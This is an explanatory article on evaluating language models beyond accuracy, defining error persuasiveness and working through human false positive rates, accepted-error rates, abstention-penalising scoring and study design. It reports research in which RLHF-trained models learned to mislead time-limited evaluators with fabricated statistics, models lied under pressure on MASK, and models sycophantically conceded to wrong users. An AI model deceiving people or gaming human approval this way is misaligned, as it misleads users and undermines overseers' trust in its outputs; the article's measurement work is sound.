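# Measuring how convincing AI errors are: evaluation beyond accuracy

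## What does an accuracy benchmark measure, and what does it leave out?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes generate false text. Developers and outside evaluators track how often this happens using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. The headline result is usually accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the known one. Accuracy doesn't measure who later reads the wrong answers or how many of those readers would notice the errors. Researchers have begun to use experiments with human readers to measure how many would notice. Error persuasiveness is a descriptive name for how likely a stated group of people, under stated conditions, is to accept a model's answer when it is wrong. The field has no standard metric under that name.

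### Items, ground truth, scoring rule, average

A benchmark consists of items, and each item pairs a question with a solution. The solution serves as the ground truth: evaluators take it as correct because it comes from a more reliable method than a quick look by one person, such as agreement among experts or a thorough set of tests for a computer program. The evaluator sends each question to the model, applies a scoring rule that turns the response into a 1 or a 0, and averages the results. For n items, with the model's answer a and the ground truth g on each item i:

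accuracy = (1/n) × Σ [aᵢ = gᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they differ. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the same definition in words. It also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which covers the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population.

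GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in graduate-level science, is a typical accuracy benchmark. Expert validators answered all 198 of its questions correctly, and at most one of three non-experts got each question right. Vals AI, a company that tests commercial models, describes its method and reports its scores in *GPQA Diamond* (2026). The prompt instructs the model to reason step by step and to finish with the words "The correct answer is" and a letter. A program extracts that letter by text matching and compares it with the answer key. The leading model used about 7,700 tokens (words or fragments of words) per question, but the program checks only the letter, not the reasoning.

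Any part of a benchmark can be faulty. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found an arithmetic problem that describes 14 bags of cookies, asks how many bags there are, and gives 2 as the official answer. They rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks and, on most of them, attributed more than half of the apparent model failures to faulty items.

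Scoring rules can also be faulty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer. When a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer picked one of the rejected options. On one probe, this alone gave one model a false lead of 29.8 percentage points. Exact matching is also unreliable because it cannot distinguish a correct paraphrase from a mistake. When *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, replaced some exact-match items with multiple-choice versions, every model's score rose by between 0.3 and 4.8 points, though some of that rise may be due to lucky guessing. Better answer keys and scorers fix these faults and produce a more accurate count of errors.

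The best models make few errors on several well-known tests. For this reason, Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. The top score on its table of September 1, 2026 was 95.45%, or nine wrong answers out of 198, and the model in second place was about half a question behind. The usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of roughly 2.9 points either way, which is wide enough to include the fifteen highest scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found a high or very high degree of the same crowding at the top on 29 of them.

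### Two wrong answers with the same score

Every wrong answer scores zero, whatever is wrong with it. In the Dutch puzzles of *The Shared Word* (2026), the solver has to find one word that fits three clues. For some of the models, annotators checked the zero-scoring answers by hand. Some were blank, others fitted one or two clues, and a few fitted all three but were missing from the answer key. All of these lower accuracy by the same amount, as does a response that reaches the length limit before it gets to a conclusion. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, therefore propose reporting separately whether a response reached an answer that could be scored.

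Those distinctions concern how the model failed. Another difference matters more to the reader of the answer. Suppose a test on a fictional town's building rules includes this question: how wide must the corridor to the fire exit be in a two-storey office for 60 people? The options are 90, 110, 120 and 150 centimetres, and the correct answer is 120. Two models both choose 90.

One response places an office for 60 people in the town's "large occupancy" class and states that this class requires 120 centimetres, but then gives the letter for 90 as its answer. The other cites a nonexistent "Amendment 14(b) of 2019", which it says lowered the minimum to 90 centimetres in buildings under three storeys. It quotes a made-up sentence from the amendment and gives the same letter.

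The scoring program extracts the same letter from both responses and gives each a zero. But one response contradicts itself, so an architect's assistant could distrust it without any outside knowledge. The other includes a false amendment. She would have to look it up to catch the error, and nothing in the response gives her a reason to.

Both patterns occur in real outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge model answers to questions about long texts. One response began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, and the evaluators spotted the mistake easily. Another supported a wrong option with fabricated statistics, and an evaluator commented that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". These are single examples chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common either pattern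 is.

### From a wrong answer to a decision

A wrong answer does damage only when someone acts on it. In the fire-exit case, the assistant reads the model's answer about the amendment. She can check it against the by-laws online, but finding the right page takes ten minutes and the drawings are due that afternoon. Whether or not she checks, she then accepts or rejects the answer. If she accepts it and acts on it, the office gets a corridor 30 centimetres too narrow.

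The error can stop at any of these points. Checking is no guarantee, because she might find some unrelated amendment from 2019 and take it as confirmation. Acceptance does not settle the matter either. The client may cancel the project, or a building inspector may measure the plans. Rejection, however, ends the path, and Wen and colleagues make the same observation about model outputs in general: people who recognise a bad output can prevent the harm by rejecting it. In terms of probability, the chance that a question leads to a decision based on a wrong answer is a product:

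P(wrong) × P(accepted, given wrong) × P(acted on, given wrong and accepted)

The middle factor accounts for both reading and checking. An accuracy benchmark estimates the first factor and ends before anyone reads the answer. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that most widely used benchmarks test systems without human involvement, although in many real deployments people supervise the systems and incorporate their outputs into something larger. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft for public comment in January 2026, also acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation, and recommends them particularly where time, expertise or resources are short.

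The first factor still matters, because if the model gives the right width, the assistant's reading habits cannot make the corridor too narrow. But the later factors depend on people, so an evaluator has to include people in the evaluation to estimate them.

### Human approval is a separate quantity

The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows what an evaluation with human judges involves. In the reading task, each evaluator received a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice and its argument. The evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators rated their confidence in the model's output as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as approval.

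The ground truth for each reading question came from three to five people working without a time limit, and each programming problem had 34 tests on average. The comparison depends on this difference in effort. If the evaluators had as much time and help, their verdicts would probably be closer to the ground truth, and there would be less to measure. The time limit also makes the study somewhat more like ordinary use, where few readers spend an hour on one answer, though the researchers chose three minutes and a different limit might give different results. The experiment does not cover the last step of the path, using the answers, because the evaluators only judged them.

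Human approval is the share of answers that people judge correct. It can move independently of accuracy, because people make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator judges correct; a false negative is a correct answer that an evaluator rejects. The human false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people judge correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of readers see the same 100 answers from one model, of which 80 are correct:

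| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Human approval | 80% | 80% |
| Human false positive rate | 80% | 20% |

Approval is 80% in both groups, the same as the model's accuracy. But group A accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so it cannot tell them apart, while group B catches four in five wrong answers. Accuracy and overall approval are therefore not enough to distinguish the two groups.

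In practice, too, human verdicts often differ from actual correctness. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the two, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between one human evaluator's verdicts and another's was higher, at 0.63. Shared habits may explain part of this. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple, so a program that handled simple inputs but failed on harder ones could get past most evaluators.

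Much of the human judgement that developers collect takes the form of preferences. On Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena, users see two unnamed models' responses to the same prompt and vote for the one they like better. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes. The calculation uses no answer key. Stanford HAI warns that preferences may not align with correctness, and points to research on biases towards a response's position, length or style.

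Human approval also enters training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers first collect human ratings of outputs, often as choices between pairs. Asking a person to rate every output during training would cost too much, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an output is correct, how people with limited time rate it, and how the reward model predicts they would rate it. Training directly optimizes the predicted rating. If the human raters tended to approve of assertive or long-winded answers, the reward model can learn to favor them too, so evaluators need to measure whether correctness rises along with the predicted rating.

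Evaluators also increasingly save human labour by having a language model grade the outputs. This LLM judge receives the question, the response and a set of instructions. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), for instance, the instructions define a severity scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0.5 means the flaw is too slight to mislead a careful reader, while 2.5 means the answer would clearly mislead a reader who acted on it. Severity differs from convincingness, since a severe error can be so obvious that nobody believes it.

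An AI judge's grades are also not interchangeable with human ones. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and several models rated the same 64 test cases. In the condition with both text and images, people's ratings of colour errors and age errors differed by about 20 points. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the difference was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

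## Can a more accurate model do more harm?

A more accurate model can do more harm than a less accurate one if people accept a larger share of its errors. This argument assumes that an error usually does harm only if someone accepts it, as in the fire-exit case, and that the share of errors people accept differs from model to model. If both are true, ranking models by accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by harm.

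The word "usually" allows for exceptions. When a program passes a model's answer straight to another program, every error takes effect without anyone reading it. A wrong answer that someone rejects can still waste an hour of their time. Evaluators can test the premise about differences between models by comparing the models' human false positive rates.

### Accepted errors per 100 answers

The accepted-error rate is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted:

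accepted-error rate = (1 − accuracy) × human false positive rate

Suppose model A is 90% accurate and its readers accept 70% of its errors. Out of 100 answers, 10 are wrong and readers accept 7 of them. Model B is 85% accurate, but its readers accept 30% of its errors, so they accept an average of 4.5 out of 15 wrong answers. Model A is more accurate, yet its readers accept over 50% more errors in total. The totals would be equal if model A's readers accepted 45% of its errors.

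The formula also shows how a more accurate model can leave readers accepting as many errors as before. Suppose a developer raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 95%, and the share of errors that readers accept rises from 40% to 80%. Before the change, readers accept 40% of the 10 errors in every 100 answers, which is 4. Afterwards, they accept 80% of 5 errors, which is also 4.

Readers' acceptance of errors could plausibly rise with accuracy. The easiest errors to see may disappear first, and readers who seldom catch a mistake may check less often. Neither reason implies that acceptance would double, though, and a larger gain in accuracy is harder to cancel. If accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, errors fall to a tenth of their former number, and acceptance would have to rise tenfold to cancel the gain, which is impossible from a starting point of 40%.

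### The cost of rejecting and checking

The accepted-error rate ignores two other costs. Suspicious readers reject some correct answers, and careful readers spend time on checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model B's readers are more suspicious and more careful than model A's:

| Per 100 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 7 | 4.5 |
| Correct answers rejected | 4.5 | 17 |
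| Answers checked | 10 | 60 |

Suppose a reader who rejects a correct answer needs 20 minutes to find it another way. Model B's users accept 2.5 fewer errors than A's but reject 12.5 more correct answers, which take 250 minutes to find again. B is then the better choice only if an accepted error does more harm than losing 100 minutes. If each check takes ten minutes, as when the architect's assistant looks up the by-laws, B's 50 additional checks add 500 minutes. B is then better only if an accepted error does more harm than losing 300 minutes.

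The architect's office should prefer B, because rebuilding a corridor that is 30 centimetres too narrow takes much longer than five hours. Someone who wants to know when a film came out loses almost nothing by believing a wrong year, and should prefer A. B's users also can't skip the checks to save time, because the checks may be the reason they accept so few errors.

### An early formal version

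Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out a similar trade-off before chatbots came into wide use. They studied classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who won't. A person receives the program's recommendation along with its confidence, and either accepts the recommendation or solves the case herself. The team's payoff depends on her choice and on whether the final decision is right:

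| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Here β is the cost of a mistake and λ is the cost of the effort to solve the case. If the program's confidence is p and the person is right with probability a when she works alone, accepting has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p)β, and solving has one of a − (1 − a)β − λ. She does better by accepting whenever

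p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who never errs, with a penalty of 1 for a mistake and 0.5 for the effort of solving a case herself, the confidence threshold is 75%. She ignores recommendations below that threshold, so the program's errors there don't affect the team's payoff. If the program gets worse at those cases but better at the ones where she relies on it, its accuracy may fall while the team's payoff rises.

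To see whether training could produce such programs, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers in the standard way and then retrained them to maximize the team's expected payoff. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, on credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. On one artificial dataset, retraining lowered a simple linear classifier's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the expected payoff from 0.52 to just over 0.6. On one of the credit datasets, a standard classifier with 73% accuracy gave the team an expected payoff of 0.487, less than the 0.5 the person would have earned without it.

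The results were worse when the researchers calculated payoffs from actual right and wrong decisions instead of estimating them from the classifier's probabilities. By that measure, retraining lowered the payoff on all four real datasets. An exhaustive search on simplified data found some classifiers with higher actual payoffs, but most of the gains on real data were tiny or absent. The study involved no human users, only a model of a perfectly rational person who takes the program's confidence at face value. It therefore proves mathematically that the most accurate program can be the worse teammate, but doesn't show how often that happens.

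### Medical advice with real users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study from Oxford, measured what happens when real people use language models. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK everyday medical scenarios, such as a persistent headache, and asked them to choose a course of action and name the conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

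Some participants consulted one of three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. When researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, which had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

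Existing tests were poor predictors of this. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. Using a language model to simulate the patients did not help much either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

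Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, and participants then left many of these out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. A participant listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so participants' choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

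The study is good evidence that a test score does not predict how well people will do with a model, but weaker evidence that a more accurate model can do more harm. Most of the failures it documents are in communication, and it did not measure how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion because it was convincing. The three models also had similar scores on their own, between 90.8% and 99.2% for naming conditions, so comparing them could reveal little about whether a less accurate model would serve people better. Newer models may do better with users, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to work with users.

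In the table above, a person who rejects a correct answer loses only 20 minutes. But one of the Oxford study's scenarios describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that requires emergency care. A person who dismisses correct advice in that situation may suffer as much as one who believes wrong advice.

### Would higher accuracy be enough?

One could object that developers should simply keep raising accuracy. Readers can't accept more errors than a model makes, so a model with more than 95.5% accuracy has a lower accepted-error rate than model B even if readers believe all of its answers.

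This is correct, and on easy questions it may be all that matters. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that accuracy will never reach 100% in real use, because some questions are ambiguous or depend on unavailable information. Models also still get many hard factual questions wrong or leave them unanswered. The most accurate model answers 68% of the questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 2026 test of specialist knowledge. Typical users would encounter errors less often, because the test's designers chose difficult questions and the models cannot look anything up.

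Acceptance still matters when choosing between highly accurate models. The leading models on a benchmark are often less than a percentage point apart. Suppose one model gets 5% of answers wrong and another 5.5%, and readers accept 50% of the first model's errors and 45% of the second's. The less accurate model then has the slightly lower accepted-error rate, 2.48% against 2.5%. When accuracies are this close, a small difference in acceptance can decide which model is safer, although the absolute difference in harm is also small.

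### Scoring rules that reward "I don't know"

Another objection is that better scoring rules already deal with the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that an accuracy benchmark gives zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model that guesses can only gain. They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and score the response as follows:

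- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points

A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point at a threshold t of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The model therefore gets the best score by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise.

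The rule can change a ranking considerably. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but if each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The accepted-error formula also needs a correction when a model can abstain. The evaluator should multiply the human false positive rate by the share of wrong answers instead of by 1 − accuracy. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, 1 − accuracy is 78%, but two thirds of that is abstentions, which contain no answer to accept, and only 26% of its responses are wrong answers.

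A later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers on every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to adopt it.

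Several benchmarks now penalise errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer, deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering pays only above 80% confidence. AA-Omniscience deducts one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

where partially correct answers and abstentions add nothing. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Version 1.1 shows how much the choice of measure matters. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the main score with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not fully correct. In late 2025 The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini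 3 Pro on the original version, unchanged from its predecessor although the new model knew more facts. The questions have changed since then, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but models can evidently learn to abstain far more often.

Abstention lowers the accepted-error rate by removing wrong answers, but these scoring rules do not measure how often readers accept the wrong answers that remain. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 28.0 loses one point, and so would an answer of 2,800, although an engineer would be much more likely to notice the second error. Suppose two models each give 70 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. Both score 50. If readers accept 80% of one model's errors and 20% of the other's, they accept 16 errors from the first model and 4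 from the second.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their framework does not distinguish errors by magnitude. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less damage than inventing the capacity limit of a lift, as their 2026 article points out. They would ideally base the penalty on the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A fixed penalty has the advantage that a program can apply it, with no need to recruit readers. It encourages a model to abstain when it is unsure, but not to make its remaining errors easier to notice. Those errors might even be harder to catch than average, because the model was confident about them.

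### Automatic checks

Developers can also use software to check a model's output before it reaches the reader. A test suite can run a program, a search tool can look up a claim, and a second model can review the first one's answer. If such checks caught every error, how convincing the errors were would not matter. Thorough checks are feasible for some tasks. For example, Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that compares each document a model drafts with the task's source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination.

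An imperfect check reduces the number of errors that reach readers, and it may also change the kind. Suppose a check catches 80% of model A's errors, so that 2 of the 10 in every 100 answers get through. If readers still accept 70% of the errors they see, they accept 1.4 per 100 answers instead of 7. But 70% is the rate for all of A's errors, including the crude ones that the check now removes. If readers accept 95% of the remaining errors, they accept 1.9 per 100 answers. The check is well worth having in either case, but an evaluator would have to show readers the errors that passed it to find the actual rate.

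The evidence that checks miss convincing errors is limited. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grading answers sometimes mark incorrect bluffs as correct. They add that search cannot fix a miscalculation, such as miscounting the letters in a word, and that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. In the Oxford study, Command R+ searched the internet before it responded, but its users still did worse than the control group at naming conditions. The study did not test the same model without search, so this result is only weak evidence about search in general.

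How persuasive an answer sounds makes no difference when the answer is checked completely, as when a proof checker verifies every step of a proof. Most questions people bring to a chatbot, including the one about the headache, have no such checker.

### Convincing answers that are correct

Persuasiveness is also useful, because a correct answer does not help someone who does not believe it. Participants in the Oxford study, for example, dropped correct suggestions. If a developer made every answer less convincing, users would accept fewer errors but also fewer correct answers.

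The case for convincing answers is stronger when the model is more accurate and the stakes are lower. Suppose a change in style raises acceptance by ten percentage points for right and wrong answers alike. If the model is 90% accurate, readers accept 9 more correct answers and 1 more wrong answer out of every 100. The change is worthwhile if an accepted error does less than nine times as much harm as an accepted correct answer does good. For a model with 95% accuracy, the limit is 19 times. In general, the limit is accuracy/(1 − accuracy), the same ratio Kalai and colleagues use to set their penalty.

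That calculation assumes that a style affects right and wrong answers equally, but it may affect them differently. Suppose the model in the fire-exit example always quoted the exact by-law and linked to it. The architect's assistant could confirm a correct width in a minute, and she would discover that an amendment was invented as soon as she followed the link. She would accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. A more assured tone would probably lead her to accept more of both.

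## How is error persuasiveness defined and computed?

Error persuasiveness depends on the people, the task, the time they have and the tools they may use. Written as a probability, with the bar meaning "given that", it is:

error persuasiveness = P(accepted | wrong; population, task, time limit, tools)

Suppose a group of architects' assistants, with three minutes per answer and no internet access, accept 14 of a model's 20 wrong answers about building rules. The model's estimated error persuasiveness is then 70% for those people under those conditions. With ten minutes per answer and the by-laws open, the same people might accept only 5 of the same 20 answers, or 25%. A model's error persuasiveness figure therefore means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

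The population also depends on how researchers screen evaluators. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for their reading task and gave each a trial round of ten arguments. They kept 35 and dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. Some ordinary users also agree blindly, so the rate among the public may be higher than among these evaluators.

### Measures in use

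The most common measure is the human false positive rate, which requires a rule for what counts as acceptance. Wen and colleagues required more than 50% confidence, which excluded "I'm not sure", although a busy person who is unsure might use the answer anyway.

Some researchers instead plant errors in a system's output and report the catch rate, the share of planted errors that people flag. Subtracting the catch rate from 100% gives only an upper limit on acceptance, because someone who doesn't flag an error may be undecided.

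Studies can also differ in which cases they include in the denominator. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets in which people, such as dermatologists judging skin lesions, made decisions with AI advice. They counted only the cases where the person's own judgement disagreed with the advice. When the advice was wrong, people gave up their correct judgement in about 20% of those cases. A human false positive rate also includes wrong answers that the person would have given anyway. If a reader sees 100 wrong answers, 40 of which match her own mistaken view, and adopts 12 of the other 60, the rate is 20% by Berger and colleagues' method, but her false positive rate is 52%.

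Another measure is how far people's confidence moves towards a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recorded the log odds that participants assigned to a language model's guess before and after they interacted with the model. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Someone whose confidence in a wrong answer rises from 20% to 45% still rejects it, but her log odds rise by about 1.2, about the same as for a rise from 50% to 77%. Participants moved towards the guess even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right.

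*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), which uses language models as judges, also weights judgments by confidence. If a reader accepts one wrong answer with 100% confidence and rejects three others with 50% confidence each, the unweighted rate is 25% and the weighted rate is 100/250, or 40%.

### Approval, persuasion, lying and sycophancy

Overall approval mixes right and wrong answers, as the earlier comparison of two reader groups showed. Total evaluation error, the share of all verdicts that are mistaken, has a similar problem because it counts accepted wrong answers and rejected correct answers together. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. One group accepts everything and makes 20 mistakes. Another rejects all 20 wrong answers but also 20 correct ones, so it makes 20 mistakes too. Both groups have a total error of 20%, but the first has a false positive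 rate of 100% and the second has a rate of 0%.

Persuasiveness in general is how far a model's output moves people towards the position it supports. A model could be very persuasive when its output is right and unconvincing when it is wrong, which would benefit its users.

Error persuasiveness also differs from dishonesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model states under pressure with what it "believes", and compare the belief with the truth. To find the belief, they ask the model about a fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief. They also give the model a prompt with an incentive to state something false, for example in a press statement. A language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims:

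- if the statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied
- if the belief contradicts the ground truth, the model is inaccurate
- if the model evades the question or shows no consistent belief, the researchers record this separately and don't count a lie

Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, and Ren and colleagues rely only on consistency. They found that honesty doesn't always increase with accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

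By this standard, a model can be honest, wrong and convincing. If the model in the fire-exit example gives 90 centimetres whenever anyone asks, its answer is an honest mistake, and the architect's assistant may still believe it. A model can also lie without convincing anyone. MASK has no human readers, so its scores don't measure whether people accept a model's answers.

Error persuasiveness concerns people accepting a model's errors, whereas sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models conceded to users who disagreed. When the user was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded in 5.3% of cases if the user appealed to authority and in 21.3% if the user kept insisting. The two problems can occur together, because a person may be especially ready to accept a wrong answer that agrees with her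 existing belief.

### Ground truth and sampling

Measuring how persuasive errors are starts with ground truth that is more reliable than the evaluators' verdicts. Otherwise, nobody can tell which is wrong when the two disagree.

The researchers then sample the model's outputs. A random sample from an accurate model contains few errors, so it helps to include more wrong answers than would occur naturally. Wen and colleagues compared two models and drew 200 of their 250 questions from those that both models got right or both got wrong, balancing the two groups. They drew the other 50 from questions that only one model got right.

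Oversampling wrong answers distorts any figure that combines right and wrong answers, so researchers have to reweight it. Suppose a model is 80% accurate but half of the sampled answers are wrong, and evaluators accept 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They accept 65% of the sample. With the true proportions, they would accept 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. The false positive rate, 40% here, needs no reweighting because it covers only wrong answers. But evaluators who find errors in half the answers may become more suspicious than ordinary users, and reweighting can't correct for that.

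### Matched errors

Two models usually get different questions wrong, and this can make one look more convincing than it is. Suppose an old model gets 40 easy and 20 hard questions wrong out of 200, while a new one gets only the 20 hard ones wrong. Readers accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them. They accept 20 of the old model's 60 errors, or 33%, and 12 of the new model's 20, or 60%. The new model's errors seem much more convincing only because none of them are on easy questions.

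Matching solves this problem by comparing the models only on questions that both get wrong. In the example, these are the 20 hard questions, and the rate is 60% for both models. Wen and colleagues computed their false positive rates this way when they compared a model before and after RLHF.

But matching creates another selection problem, because the questions that both models get wrong aren't typical of either model's errors. In the example, applying the matched rate of 60% to the old model's 60 errors would imply that readers accept 36 of them, when they actually accept 20. An evaluator should therefore use the rate for all of a model's errors to calculate the accepted-error rate, and use the matched rate only to test whether one model's arguments for its wrong answers are more convincing.

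The matched rate also depends on which other model is used for comparison, so it is hard to use for ranking models. If ten models must all fail on the same question, few questions may remain, and some of those may have a faulty answer key, in which case an evaluator who accepts a "wrong" answer may be right.

Two models can make different errors even on a matched question. The reading questions had two options, so two wrong models chose the same one and differed only in their arguments. But a program can fail in many ways. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, both programs were wrong, but one passed 58.3% of the tests and the other 26.8%. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of hasty generalisations and false dilemmas higher than that of slippery-slope arguments. A difference in how convincing two programs are on a matched problem could therefore come from the type of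 bug as well as from how the code presents it.

### Blinding, time and pay

Evaluators shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, so that the test isolates the effect of the text. *Label Over Logic?* found that cues about an argument's source biased people's judgements of fallacies more than language models'. Wen and colleagues hid the model's identity and didn't let anyone judge the same question twice, because a question would be easier to judge the second time. But in ordinary use, people know which chatbot they are using, and its reputation may affect how readily they believe it, so a blind test can miss part of what makes its errors convincing.

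Evaluators should have the same time limit and tools for every model. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their programming interface so that evaluators could not paste the code into ChatGPT. They also checked whether evaluators had worked less on one model's outputs. For both models, evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent about nine minutes per program in the programming task.

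How evaluators are paid also affects their verdicts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard result that the best cutoff for a yes-or-no judgement depends on the payoffs for each kind of correct and mistaken response. If evaluators earn a large bonus for catching errors, they have a reason to reject more answers.

The reading task paid $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50 otherwise. The programming task based pay on confidence:

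| | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confidence | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confidence | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

An evaluator with no idea whether a program works can expect $5 from guessing with full confidence, $3 from guessing with 75% confidence and $2 from saying she is unsure. Full confidence always pays the most. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage evaluators from choosing "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. To measure confidence, a study needs a scoring rule under which people earn the most by reporting their actual confidence.

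### Repeated raters and items

The last step is to calculate a margin of error. Suppose 20 evaluators each judge the same 50 wrong answers and accept half of them. The usual formula, which assumes that all 1,000 judgements are independent, gives a margin of about 3 points either way. If the evaluators all accept the same answers and reject the rest, the sample is effectively 50 answers, and the margin is about 14 points. A few very trusting evaluators can distort the result in the same way.

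One solution is a mixed model, a regression with separate terms for variation between items and between people. Berger and colleagues used mixed models with terms for each case and each dataset, and in some analyses for each person. Another solution is the cluster bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws whole groups of judgements at random, recalculates the result each time and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. Drawing all the judgements on an item together accounts for differences between items. To generalise to new readers, researchers also have to resample the readers.

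### Signal detection

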